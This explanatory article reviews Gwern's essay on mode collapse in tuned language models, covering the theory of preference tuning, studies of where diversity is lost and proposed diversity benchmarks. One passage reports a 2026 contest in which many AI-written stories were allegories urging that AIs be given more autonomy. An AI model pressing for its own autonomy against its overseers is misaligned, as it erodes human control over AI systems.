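# Gwern's proposal to benchmark mode collapse and creativity loss in tuned language models

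## What does Gwern's essay argue?

*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* is a 2024 essay about a weakness of chatbots. When a chatbot gets the same open-ended request a hundred times, its answers resemble each other far more than they need to. The essay's author, Gwern Branwen, is a pseudonymous researcher and writer who publishes long essays on his website, Gwern.net. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in an introduction that Gwern reprints in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, called him one of the first people to see how far language models would improve as developers scaled them up.

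Every chatbot begins as a base model, which developers train on an enormous body of writing to predict the text that comes next. Given the opening line of a poem, a base model continues it in one of the many ways such poems do, rhymed or unrhymed, good or bad. It makes a poor assistant because it may follow a question with another question, as ordinary text sometimes does. Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference tuning, in which it learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict raters' choices and the language model then learns to score well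 on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

Mode collapse is a model's tendency to give a few similar outputs where many different ones would be equally good. *NoveltyBench* (2025), a later benchmark of diversity, illustrates this with everyday requests. Five people asked for a joke or the best book of all time will probably give five different answers, but GPT-4 asked for a film, or Claude 3 asked for holiday destinations, often gives variations on the same few ideas. Gwern's usual example is poetry. ChatGPT in 2024 wrote rhyming quatrains, and in *Generative AI mode collapse* Gwern describes tuned models that refuse to write unrhymed poetry or quietly steer an unrhymed draft towards rhyme. Tuned models are also bad at producing random numbers, so the problem is not limited to matters of taste. In images,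 the example is "the Midjourney look", the house style of the image generator Midjourney. Gwern blames post-training, and preference tuning above all, though experiments are needed to show how much damage each stage does. He objects only to unintended narrowing, since post-training is meant to narrow a base model's behaviour somewhat to make it a useful assistant.

### Scores, averages and motivation

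Gwern's argument starts with how developers measure progress. A typical benchmark scores each output and averages the scores. If one model writes a hundred different poems that each deserve eight out of ten, and another writes a single eight-out-of-ten poem a hundred times, both average eight. More careful scoring would not separate them, because each poem is scored on its own and the models differ only in how varied their poems are. Gwern sees a symptom of this problem in Claude 3, which many users liked best in 2024 but which did not always top the rankings, even on tasks that looked creative. Image-generation researchers do have measures that compare whole sets of pictures, and Gwern says these already show how much apparent progress came from sacrificing diversity.

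A 2026 contest for AI-written fiction showed a kind of sameness that readers can miss when they read stories individually. A large fraction of the stories could be read as subtle allegories about chatbots, typically about the powerlessness of AIs and the moral importance of giving them more autonomy. In *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, the Hacker News user networked quoted Gwern as saying that most judges had not noticed this while reading the semifinalists. The exact fraction is somewhat doubtful because allegories are easy to find when one looks for them.

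Preference tuning adds a second problem, in Gwern's view, because what the model learns from it is mass popularity. The usual reward model takes the Bradley–Terry form. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a single number r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their two numbers. The rater's identity appears nowhere in the formula. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives the tuned model that best trades reward against staying close to the starting model π_ref:

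π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here β sets how strongly the tuning holds the model to its starting point. For example, if 60% of raters prefer rhymed poems and 40% prefer unrhymed ones, and the starting model writes each kind half the time, the gap in reward is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. With β = 1, the tuned model rhymes 60% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.1, the odds in favour of rhyme become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the 40% of raters who prefer unrhymed poems almost never get one. (The DPO experiments included both values of β, among others.) Averaging over raters therefore produces collapse only when it is combined with hard optimisation.

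Gwern also cites *Direct Preference Optimization* for the way researchers treat disagreement. It found that people disagreed up to 35% of the time on a simple summarisation task, and used this to justify letting a language model stand in for the raters. The 35% figure is correct, but it applies to comparisons between summaries from two strong methods. When one summary came from the weakest method in the study, people disagreed only 13% of the time. GPT-4 disagreed with people at roughly the same rates, which is why the paper calls it a reasonable proxy. People disagreed most where the summaries were closest in quality. They may have had different tastes or chosen at random between equally good summaries, and agreement rates alone are not enough to determine which.

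Gwern does not think the problem is fundamental. The music company Suno's lyrics used to rhyme so regularly that its songs became repetitive, but they improved in version 4, which came with a language model tuned for lyrics. Midjourney added a control for reducing its styling and a feature that learns a user's taste, and Gwern found the pictures much more satisfactory for his own purposes. These are one attentive user's impressions, with no measurement before and after, but they suggest that companies act when their customers are paying for songs and pictures. Makers of general chatbots have less reason to act, because poets and novelists are a small market and programmers a lucrative one, and people in AI labs understand programming and want help with it themselves. Gwern hopes that public rankings could supply the missing motivation, given how hard developers already work to climb the existing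 ones. He sketches some two dozen tests, most of which score whole sets of outputs or several texts against each other, without human raters.

Gwern admits that ordinary people who rate poems, prose or pictures prefer the ones from tuned models because of the mode collapse. He compares the style to Hallmark films and Thomas Kinkade's paintings, which have their place; the harm comes when a model can produce nothing else. If buyers like the collapsed style, though, a developer who climbs a diversity ranking may lose customers. Gwern expects the opposite, that models which do well on such tests will somehow be more satisfying and less exhausting to talk to. People may well enjoy a style in one poem and tire of it over six months, but the essay offers no data on long-term use to support his prediction.

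### One scale of taste, or many

In an online discussion of the essay, a commenter suggested that if ordinary raters are the problem, developers should hire better ones. Makers of image generators have had considerable success with models that score aesthetic quality, and the commenter thought the same should work for prose. Developers could collect judgements from professional editors and literary talent scouts, or train the scoring model on sales, awards and reviews. The commenter argued that people largely agree about which prose is good and which is dreadful but differ on the finer points, so a developer should not optimize too hard for a single score. For finer control, a model could learn from books paired with reviews from many aesthetic viewpoints, and users could then ask for a particular kind of excellence.

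Gwern replied that developers already do this, and that it was what he was criticising. A new panel changes whose average the model learns, but the model still learns an average unless the panel consists only of the current user. He said nobody would accept the same reasoning about food, which would put the Big Mac at the top of one objective scale. He also argued that someone who wants outstanding writing is looking for a one-in-ten-thousand sample. At that level of selection, the piece that most pleases the average rater is unlikely to be the one that most pleases a given reader, even if the two broadly agree about ordinary samples. Learning from varied reviews would help only to the extent that the model implicitly learned individual reviewers' preferences, in which case it would be better to model individuals explicitly.

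The two of them are partly answering different complaints. Better raters might well improve a chatbot's default prose, but they would not widen its range. Where the two do disagree, it is over how much raters' personal tastes matter. A rater's opinion of a text can be treated as the sum of a quality that everyone perceives, a personal taste and some noise. One scale will serve nearly everybody if the personal part is small, but no panel can fix the problem if it is large. A developer could estimate the split by showing raters the same pair of texts twice, and by checking whether a person's earlier choices predict their later ones better than the crowd's choices do. Gwern asked a developer of a major image generator about the split, and the next night asked a senior person at a language-model company, but neither had any idea what it was.

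The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize has since been an accidental test of literary judges. Several of its regional winners appear to be AI-written, according to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, which relies in part on Pangram, a detector that wrongly flags at most about one human text in two hundred. One sign is repetition across stories. New Statesman's *Art against the machine* (2026) notes that things hum in "The Serpent in the Grove", a prize story that Pangram rated as wholly AI-written, as they do in the story that OpenAI's Sam Altman posted in March 2025 to show off a model's fiction. A judge who reads only one such story has no reason to object to the humming. A few suspected cases can't establish how much expert raters would help, but they suggest that even judges with good taste miss repetition across stories when they assess one story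 at a time, as the benchmarks do.

### Could the loss become permanent?

Gwern's largest claim is that mode collapse may be an existential risk in its own right. He uses the term in its original sense, which covers any permanent blighting of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through the loss of a core value such as art. He argues that AI capabilities are improving quickly while the values in the models stay the same or even get worse, and gives the step from the image generator DALL·E 2 to DALL·E 3 as an example. If AI systems learn from human writing and then improve themselves, each round might lose more of the original, ending in a permanent, simplified caricature of human morality and aesthetics. This would happen only if people came to imitate model prose, training on model output passed on and deepened the loss, and nobody could ever reverse it.

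Imitation has the best support. Gwern's own evidence is anecdotal. When he accused people of pasting in ChatGPT's text, some insisted that they had written it themselves, having learned to write from ChatGPT. Many of them were learners of English in India, China or Africa. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article by Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), reviews firmer evidence. When a language model polishes people's Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity and reveal less about the writer's age, gender, politics and personality. In experiments on creative ideas, participants who had ChatGPT's help produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, but different people's ideas were more alike. People who wrote alongside a model that researchers had set up to praise or criticise social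 media shifted towards that position in a later survey.

Most of this evidence shows what models do to text while people are using them. Only the survey found an effect on people afterwards, and only a short time afterwards. Sourati and colleagues say that the field lacks long-term studies, and that it is an open question whether any changes in how people reason and remember are irreversible. They also grant that some standardisation does good, for instance by reducing bias against nonstandard dialects. The essay doesn't mention that a learner who can now write fluent, bland English has gained something too.

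Developers do train models on model output. Gwern notes that so many companies use ChatGPT's text to build and grade their own systems that even models without RLHF end up imitating its mode collapse. It is less clear whether the loss deepens with each round, and Gwern himself makes much of the case that it does not. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen* (2022), he argues that a consistent error is easy for the next model to recognise, so it becomes one more style that users can request or avoid. In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), he dismisses the laboratory results on "model collapse" as inapplicable to real training. Model collapse, which is different from mode collapse, is the decline in performance over successive models when each trains on the output of the last. Experiments support him. Kazdan, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2024) and the later version of their paper, *Collapse or Thrive*, trace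 the decline to discarding the real data, and find that developers can avoid it by letting real and generated data accumulate together.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The reassuring results concern whether a new model can still learn the full range of human writing, while Gwern worries about what a tuned model produces by default. A base model may retain every style even if the model tuned from it uses only one. Sourati and colleagues report that stylistic sameness in default output appears to worsen as developers train on more generated text, but there is no comparable evidence that the loss compounds without limit.

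The hardest part to believe is that nobody would ever correct the loss, and Gwern argues against it by insisting that fixes are easy and pointing to companies that made them. Researchers have also begun to fine-tune models on several valid answers per prompt and to give extra weight to rare, good answers in preference tuning, though Sourati and colleagues doubt that such methods have yet produced more than superficial variety. The best reply on Gwern's behalf is that the premises are not independent. People will correct the loss only if somebody notices it and minds, and fewer will complain if readers' tastes drift towards model prose and language models do more of the grading. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* has a small example of the grading problem. Its critic's first impression was that the stories were not slop but not especially good, while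 ChatGPT rated them very highly.

Even so, the old books would still exist, and a later generation could go back to them. The loss would be permanent only if AI systems with impoverished values had enough control over the future to stop anyone from doing that. Evidence about chatbots' prose is barely relevant to whether AI systems will have that much control.

### Generating many and keeping few

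The more immediate harm is to people who already write with these models. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, an overview of his experiments through mid-2025, Gwern (2025) reports that the models "finally seem at the point where you can curate good stuff". He has a model brainstorm many variants, rank them and select among them, and he found the results useful for his nonfiction essays. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern (2025) estimates how much information a person contributes to such work. Picking the best of four images conveys at most two bits about what the person wants, and five to ten rounds of picking convey at most twenty. He counts up to 65 bits in one of his own illustrations, including the prompt, his stored preferences and later edits, compared with fewer than ten in a careless blog picture.

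Mode collapse undermines this method because choosing between four nearly identical candidates conveys almost no information. It also reduces the gain in quality from picking the best draft. If the quality of a model's drafts follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so a model with a fifth of the spread gains a fifth as much from the same number of drafts. Gwern contends that tuning has made it useless to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word, because the spread of outputs stays the same at any setting. In the 2025 overview he worries most about small collapsed models, which are tempting to use for producing hundreds of drafts because they are cheap and easy to run, but whose drafts are too similar to give the writer a real choice.

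## Does preference tuning cause the loss of diversity?

The early case against preference tuning rested partly on text-davinci-002, a tuned OpenAI model that had never been through RLHF. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared it with the base model davinci in *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the post that attached the term "mode collapse" to tuned language models. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost identically every time that there is no one answer. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When Janus rewrote answers partway through and let the tuned model continue, the text usually came back to the same ending.

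Raising the temperature did not restore diversity. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon became nonsense, though they followed the usual template up to the first nonsense word. The tuned model gave the most likely next word such a high probability that a temperature high enough to produce a different word also produced words that made no sense.

The post originally blamed RLHF in its title. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and apologised for the error. According to a comment under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. When another commenter asked which models had written those outputs, OpenAI's Jan Leike said they were a mix of previously trained models, with very few samples from base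 models, if any. So text-davinci-002's mode collapse may have come from training on the outputs of RLHF models, but Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the models in the mix.

A follow-up from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tried the random-number prompts on text-davinci-003, which did have RLHF. The fixation on 97 was gone, and no model was consistently the most collapsed across the prompts. One commenter was unconvinced because hours of generating Japanese waka verse with text-davinci-003 had not produced a single usable poem, while text-davinci-002 had switched topics and forms easily. The commenter suspected the problem was the post's measure, which was how uncertain each model was about the next word. A model can be uncertain about wording and still end every story at a wedding party, as one over-tuned model did. Comparing embeddings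 of whole texts might capture this sameness better, but the post's writer had already tried that and given up because the embeddings put similar answers far apart.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) provided more systematic evidence. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), it found that RLHF made summaries less diverse, both among answers to a single prompt and across prompts, but didn't meaningfully change diversity in instruction following.

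### What the objective aims for

In theory, preference tuning is quite capable of causing collapse by itself, as the example of rhymed and unrhymed poems showed. The formula behind that example implies that the odds between two answers are

π(y₁|x) / π(y₂|x) = [π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β)

The constant β is the weight on the KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the starting model's. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings can make the odds even more lopsided than the 58 to 1 in the poetry example. With β = 0.001, one of their examples of a weak penalty, a reward gap of 0.01 produces odds of about 22,000 to 1, although that gap corresponds to raters choosing one answer over the other only 50.25% of the time.

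Equal rewards do not preserve diversity either. In training on problems with checkable answers, every correct solution may earn the same reward. The exponential then equals one, and the odds between correct solutions stay the same as in the starting model. If the starting model produces one correct proof 99 times as often as another, the ideal tuned model does too, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues fix this by raising the reward of a good but rare answer by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the starting probabilities, which exactly cancels its disadvantage. In their experiments this increased diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules.

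Maximising average reward pushes a model towards giving only its highest-scoring answer, even with no KL penalty, though the title of their paper might suggest that the penalty is to blame. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point and adds that the penalty only counteracts the pressure. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the model's probability of producing it, so that the model learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. All of these results describe the model that training aims for. A real run may stop well short of it, so the formulas can't show how much diversity a particular chatbot has lost.

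### A taste for the familiar

The poetry example depends on raters disagreeing, but *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cause of collapse that applies even when they all agree. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so raters may rate an answer higher for being conventional. The paper models this by adding α log π_ref(y|x) to the reward, where α is the strength of the bias and the base model's probability, π_ref(y|x), is used as a measure of how typical the text is. The ideal tuned model then raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ = 1 + α/β, which sharpens them whenever α is positive.

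To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether the more typical answer scored higher on helpfulness. It tended to, and they estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two base models supplied the probabilities. If β is 0.1, for example, an α of 0.57 gives γ = 6.7. If the base model tells one of two equally good jokes twice as often as the other, the tuned model would then tell it about 104 times as often. Without the bias toward typical answers, the jokes would earn equal rewards and the ratio would stay at 2 to 1.

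The estimate may overstate the bias, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Familiar wording is often clearer, and a rater asked about helpfulness should reward clarity. However, raters' reasons for favouring typical text make no difference to the loss of diversity.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of asking for one joke. They report that this increases diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request, and in one comparison it recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. On a scale where 100 is the most diverse, poems went from 11.4 to 21.9 and jokes from 30.0 to 62.5. Much of this gain comes from asking for several answers at once, since requests for five answers without probabilities scored 18.3 for poems and 58.8 for jokes.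 Human raters saw the same pattern for jokes, but for poems they found a clearer benefit from the probabilities.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit in asking a model for probabilities over just asking it for all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, a hundred answers from GPT-4o covered 87% of the possibilities when the prompt asked for probabilities and 93% when it didn't. Asking for probabilities helped a small Llama model slightly. Whichever wording is best, these gains show that a tuned model can still produce much more variety than it gives in reply to an ordinary request.

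### Following one model family through training

Researchers need checkpoints of the same model from before and after each training stage to find out which stage reduces diversity. Developers of commercial chatbots seldom release these, but the Allen Institute for AI released them for its Olmo 3 family. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions of value. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt and measured semantic diversity as the average distance between the outputs' embeddings.

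The checkpoints belong to three lines that come from one base model. The Think line learns to reason before answering, and in its SFT stage it is trained on about 2.3 million worked answers from the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line starts from the Think model after SFT and is trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then go through DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's semantic diversity, averaged over the tasks.

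| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Preference tuning was therefore a minor cause in Think and a substantial one in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to Think's two similar teachers, which had already narrowed its answers so much that DPO had little diversity left to remove. The 38% figure for Instruct needs careful interpretation because this line began SFT from a model that had already lost 62%. Training on more varied examples then restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

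The averages combine tasks with very different results. Judging by the study's figures for each task, SFT accounts for nearly four fifths of Instruct's total loss on stories and almost nine tenths of Think's. On summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, DPO accounts for about 70% of Instruct's loss. The essay is mostly about creative writing, where most of these models' loss of diversity came before preference tuning.

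Stories also had the largest absolute loss of diversity. The base model's 16 stories per prompt contained 6.9 effective modes on average, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. But a length-corrected measure of distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in Think, so anyone who looked only at vocabulary would have concluded that the stories had become more varied.

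An LLM judge, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues treat these verdicts as supplementary because LLM judges have known weaknesses with creative work. The verdicts on Instruct call for extra caution because it was trained on GPT-4.1's writing. Still, base models often ramble or fail to do what the prompt asks, so the tuned stories probably are better on average.

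RL-Zero kept essentially all of the base model's diversity on stories, but this is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because RL-Zero had no rewards for storytelling. It also won only about half of its comparisons with the base model, which suggests that training had barely affected its fiction. Rewards that did apply to the task could reduce diversity. On code, the version that learned from pass-or-fail tests kept 90% of the base model's diversity, while the version trained with general rewards kept 100%.

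The study covers one family of 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and none of them went through classic RLHF with human raters. The DPO stages used automatically constructed pairs, some judged by GPT models. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether majority taste or people's preference for typical text causes collapse. The lines also differ in several ways, so Karouzos and colleagues say only that where the collapse occurs varies with the training data.

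Their conclusion that nobody can fix the loss at inference time alone, after training has finished, is too strong. It rests on an experiment that suppressed the Think models' reasoning and, they report, recovered no diversity on any task. But in their own results for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, the finished Think model's diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 without reasoning, not far below the base model's 0.279. The summaries' quality fell badly, so much of the extra variety may have been bad summaries. However, the experiment did not test asking for several different answers, the method that worked for Zhang and colleagues.

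### Lost variety or removed mistakes

A base model's outputs differ partly because many of them are wrong. If it solves a sum correctly half the time and makes a different mistake each time it fails, a model that always gets the sum right will look less diverse, but this isn't a problem. Karouzos and colleagues cite Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, for the view that tuning reduces diversity only through this kind of quality control.

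They tested this on six tasks with checkable answers, measuring the diversity of all 16 outputs and then of only the correct ones. Any fall among the correct outputs is real narrowing. The objection is mostly wrong for IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about format, because 83% of the fall remained after they removed the errors. The share was 57–64% in mathematics and 38% on one set of programming problems. It was less than 10% on another set, HumanEval, where the objection is nearly right.

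Stories have no correct answers, so this method can't show how much of the fall from 6.9 modes to 2.6 came from losing failed stories. Some of the base model's variety was probably incoherent or off topic. IFEval may be a better guide to fiction than the programming problems, since it allows many different acceptable texts, but that is a guess. A direct test would have readers discard the failed stories and compare the diversity of the rest.

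Losing correct alternatives also reduces the benefit of sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one, a common way to improve a model's accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, this method raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had less room to improve. But of two models that were both about 49% accurate on algebra, the one with twice the diversity among its correct answers gained 15 points from the method, while the other gained 7.

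### What supervised fine-tuning copies

Skobelev and colleagues give good reason to doubt that imitation itself narrows a model, even if SFT caused most of the loss on stories. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or how similar such answers are on average, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is too diverse.

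They tested four small instruction-tuned models on three large surveys of public opinion. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's responses, all four were close to 1. On programming problems, the models started on both sides of the human level, from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them towards it. The gap between the model's and the people's rates of coincidence also provably can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, for instance, the rates differ by at most 0.1. A model that imitates people well enough must therefore vary about as much as they do.

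Survey answers and short programs are much simpler than fiction, and a developer would need plenty of human examples for every kind of writing. But the result changes how to read the Olmo figures, because the SFT stages there imitated other tuned models, including GPT-4, which had itself been through RLHF. Some of the loss that the table attributes to SFT may therefore come from the preference tuning of those models. The same possibility arises with text-davinci-002 and with Gwern's observation about models trained on ChatGPT's text. Properly separating the effects of SFT and preference tuning would require training the same base model once on people's answers and once on chatbots' answers to the same prompts.

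### Narrow defaults and lost abilities

Gwern complains that chatbots write rhymed quatrains by default and may keep rhyming when the user asks them not to. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) separates these two problems. A model has a narrow default if it favours one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, and it has lost steerability if it no longer adopts another on request. A narrow default can be harmless if users can override it.

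One study trained models to favor one side of each of six cultural differences, such as individualism against collectivism, using multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. It used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama model and a Gemma model, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on the Llama model. Under SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly every new question. With further training, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to take the other side, as did the models trained with DPO and RLHF. A weaker KL penalty made this decline worse.

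Dierking and colleagues found that on the questions where steering failed, the models usually could not tell which of two answers expressed the requested view, and that most of the failures were not refusals. Further training on this recognition task alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the models' default behavior mostly unchanged. When the models answered in their own words, steerability lasted longer but eventually declined too.

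The experiment used a deliberately one-sided training signal, so it shows what heavy training pressure can do, and commercial chatbots may have been trained under far less. It also shows a limit of remedies that rely on prompting, since asking for five different poems helps only while the model can still write them.

Gwern's note on mode collapse attributes it to instruction tuning as well as RLHF, which fits the evidence better than the essay's emphasis on preference tuning. Preference tuning can cause collapse by itself, and in the Instruct line it removed nearly a quarter of the base model's diversity. But in the only one of these studies that follows a model through each stage, most of the loss of diversity in stories happened during SFT. The best defence of the essay is that preference tuning had already made the teacher models less diverse, and SFT passed this on. That is plausible,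 and the results on human data support it indirectly, but it would mean that a developer who gave up preference tuning and kept training on chatbot text would still end up with a narrow model.

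## How would the proposed tests work?

Gwern's tests use only the finished model's output, so they work the same way whichever stage of training narrows the model. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity* sketches each test in a few sentences and gives no full prompts, sample sizes or results. Anyone who implements a test has to supply these, as andrewimpellitteri (2025) did in *creativity_bench* soon after the essay appeared.

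### What a test has to do

Gwern wants to score several texts together. Scoring one text at a time misses repetition across texts, and developers can easily tune a model to raise that kind of score without improving anything else. Copying the image researchers' measures would not help much, because a measure of how far a chatbot's answers differ from ordinary web text would mostly detect the narrowing that its developers intended.

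The tests also have to run without human raters, who are slow and expensive. Gwern says raters increasingly cheat by using AI, even at premium data-labelling companies such as Scale AI. He also doubts that human baselines matter much, because GPT-4 arguably already beats people on the Torrance Tests, a standard set of creativity exercises. The exercises might still help to compare models with each other.

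In the online discussion of the essay, Gwern added that a test must work through an ordinary text API, which lets a program send a prompt to a model and get text back. He has little interest in the creativity of small open models that nobody uses. He cares most about the closed models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because they generate most of the AI text that people will read. Outsiders can't retrain these models or inspect their internal numbers.

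### The case for measuring compression

The API requirement came up because a commenter suggested an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), he argues that data interests an observer only while the observer is learning to compress it (describe it in fewer bits). A dark room is boring because the observer can already predict everything in it, and white noise is boring because the observer never gets better at predicting it.

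The commenter proposed measuring how many bits a language model needs to encode a text, letting the model learn from the text or a summary of it, and then measuring again. The score is the reduction in bits, so a story that takes 1,000 bits before the learning and 700 afterwards scores 300. Random letters score about zero, provided the model can't memorise them.

Gwern objected that this needs the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), which the leading chatbots mostly don't provide. This is still a problem. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reports that models in the GPT-5 series reject such requests, although GPT-5.1 returned some probabilities. However, one model can measure the surprise in text that another model wrote, so a tester could collect stories from closed chatbots and score them all with an open model. Gwern suggests something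 similar for one of his own tests.

Gwern's doubts about whether compression captures creativity are more persuasive. He sees little resemblance between the words a language model scores as improbable and what he finds interesting. The commenter replied, fairly, that this comparison involves no learning, which is central to Schmidhuber's idea. But the commenter's own experiments did involve learning, and in one of them an announcement by OpenAI's board scored as more novel than Wikipedia's article on LK-99, a supposed room-temperature superconductor. The commenter agreed that Gwern's tests seemed a better way to measure creativity. However, several of them would give noise a high score, which Schmidhuber's approach avoids.

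### Rankings and distances

Most of the tests compare texts in one of two ways. A judge model can rank texts by their similarity to a famous story or to an earlier output, and the tested model does better if its texts rank as less similar on average. Alternatively, a program can turn the texts into embeddings and calculate the distances between them. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them.

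Rankings don't measure how much stories differ, since even ten nearly identical stories have a first and a last place. Distances do, but the raw numbers can mislead. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, notes that embeddings tend to cluster in a narrow cone, so even texts with unrelated meanings get high similarities. Tacheny rescales the similarities to match people's judgements of sentence pairs. This preserves the order of the pairs, but it can change which model has the higher average or total, and several of Gwern's scores are averages or totals.

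### Repeating a task until the model runs out

In the Free Association test, the tester asks the model for whatever words come to mind, then counts the different words and notes how long it takes for one to recur. This should expose a model that keeps repeating a few words. Gwern suggests using the results to estimate the model's total vocabulary, as ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have seen. He would not divide the count by the number of requests, because that would favour a model that quickly exhausts a small vocabulary.

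A common formula for this is Chao1, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of different words seen, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. Suppose a model produces 120 different words, 40 of them once and 20 of them twice. The estimate is 120 + 40²/(2 × 20) = 160. If another model also produces 120 different words, but only 10 of them once and 50 twice, the estimate is 121, so it has almost no new words left to produce. The formula assumes independent draws. A model writing one long list has its earlier words in context and can avoid them, so separate requests would suit the formula better.

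A model could do very well on this test by reciting a dictionary or inventing nonsense words. Gwern's version with several models scores a sequence by how improbable it is under other models. This would give a recited dictionary a low score, but it would reward nonsense words even more.

The Telephone Game starts from a short summary. The model expands it into a story, summarises the story, expands the new summary, and so on. A collapsed model should soon settle on one story, so the score is the number of rounds until two successive expansions are the same. Gwern expects exact matching to be good enough, since tuned models vary so little, and suggests measuring similarity of wording or embeddings as a fallback.

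The fallback will almost certainly be necessary. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always choose the most likely next token, but still got 80 different answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so two randomly chosen answers would match at most about 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers vary because a busy server processes requests in larger batches, which changes the rounding errors in its calculations.

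Testers can't always set the temperature to 0. A user in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default value of 1. OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models, warns that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. With exact matching, a model could tell essentially the same story in different words every round and never reach the stopping point.

Comparing only successive texts could also miss repetition. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two versions, so each paraphrase resembled the one two steps earlier. Raising the temperature made the paraphrases differ more but did not break the cycle, and raising it further produced nonsense. Expanding and summarising may not produce such cycles,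 but a tester could easily detect them by comparing each expansion with all the earlier ones.

The result will depend heavily on the prompt. Tacheny ran two 50-step loops with one small model, starting from the same sentence. When the prompt asked for a slightly more fluent sentence with the same meaning, the text settled after about 20 steps. When it asked the model to summarise the sentence and then negate its main idea, the text never settled. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that restrictive prompts and temperature control reduced distortion in chains that mainly involved translation.

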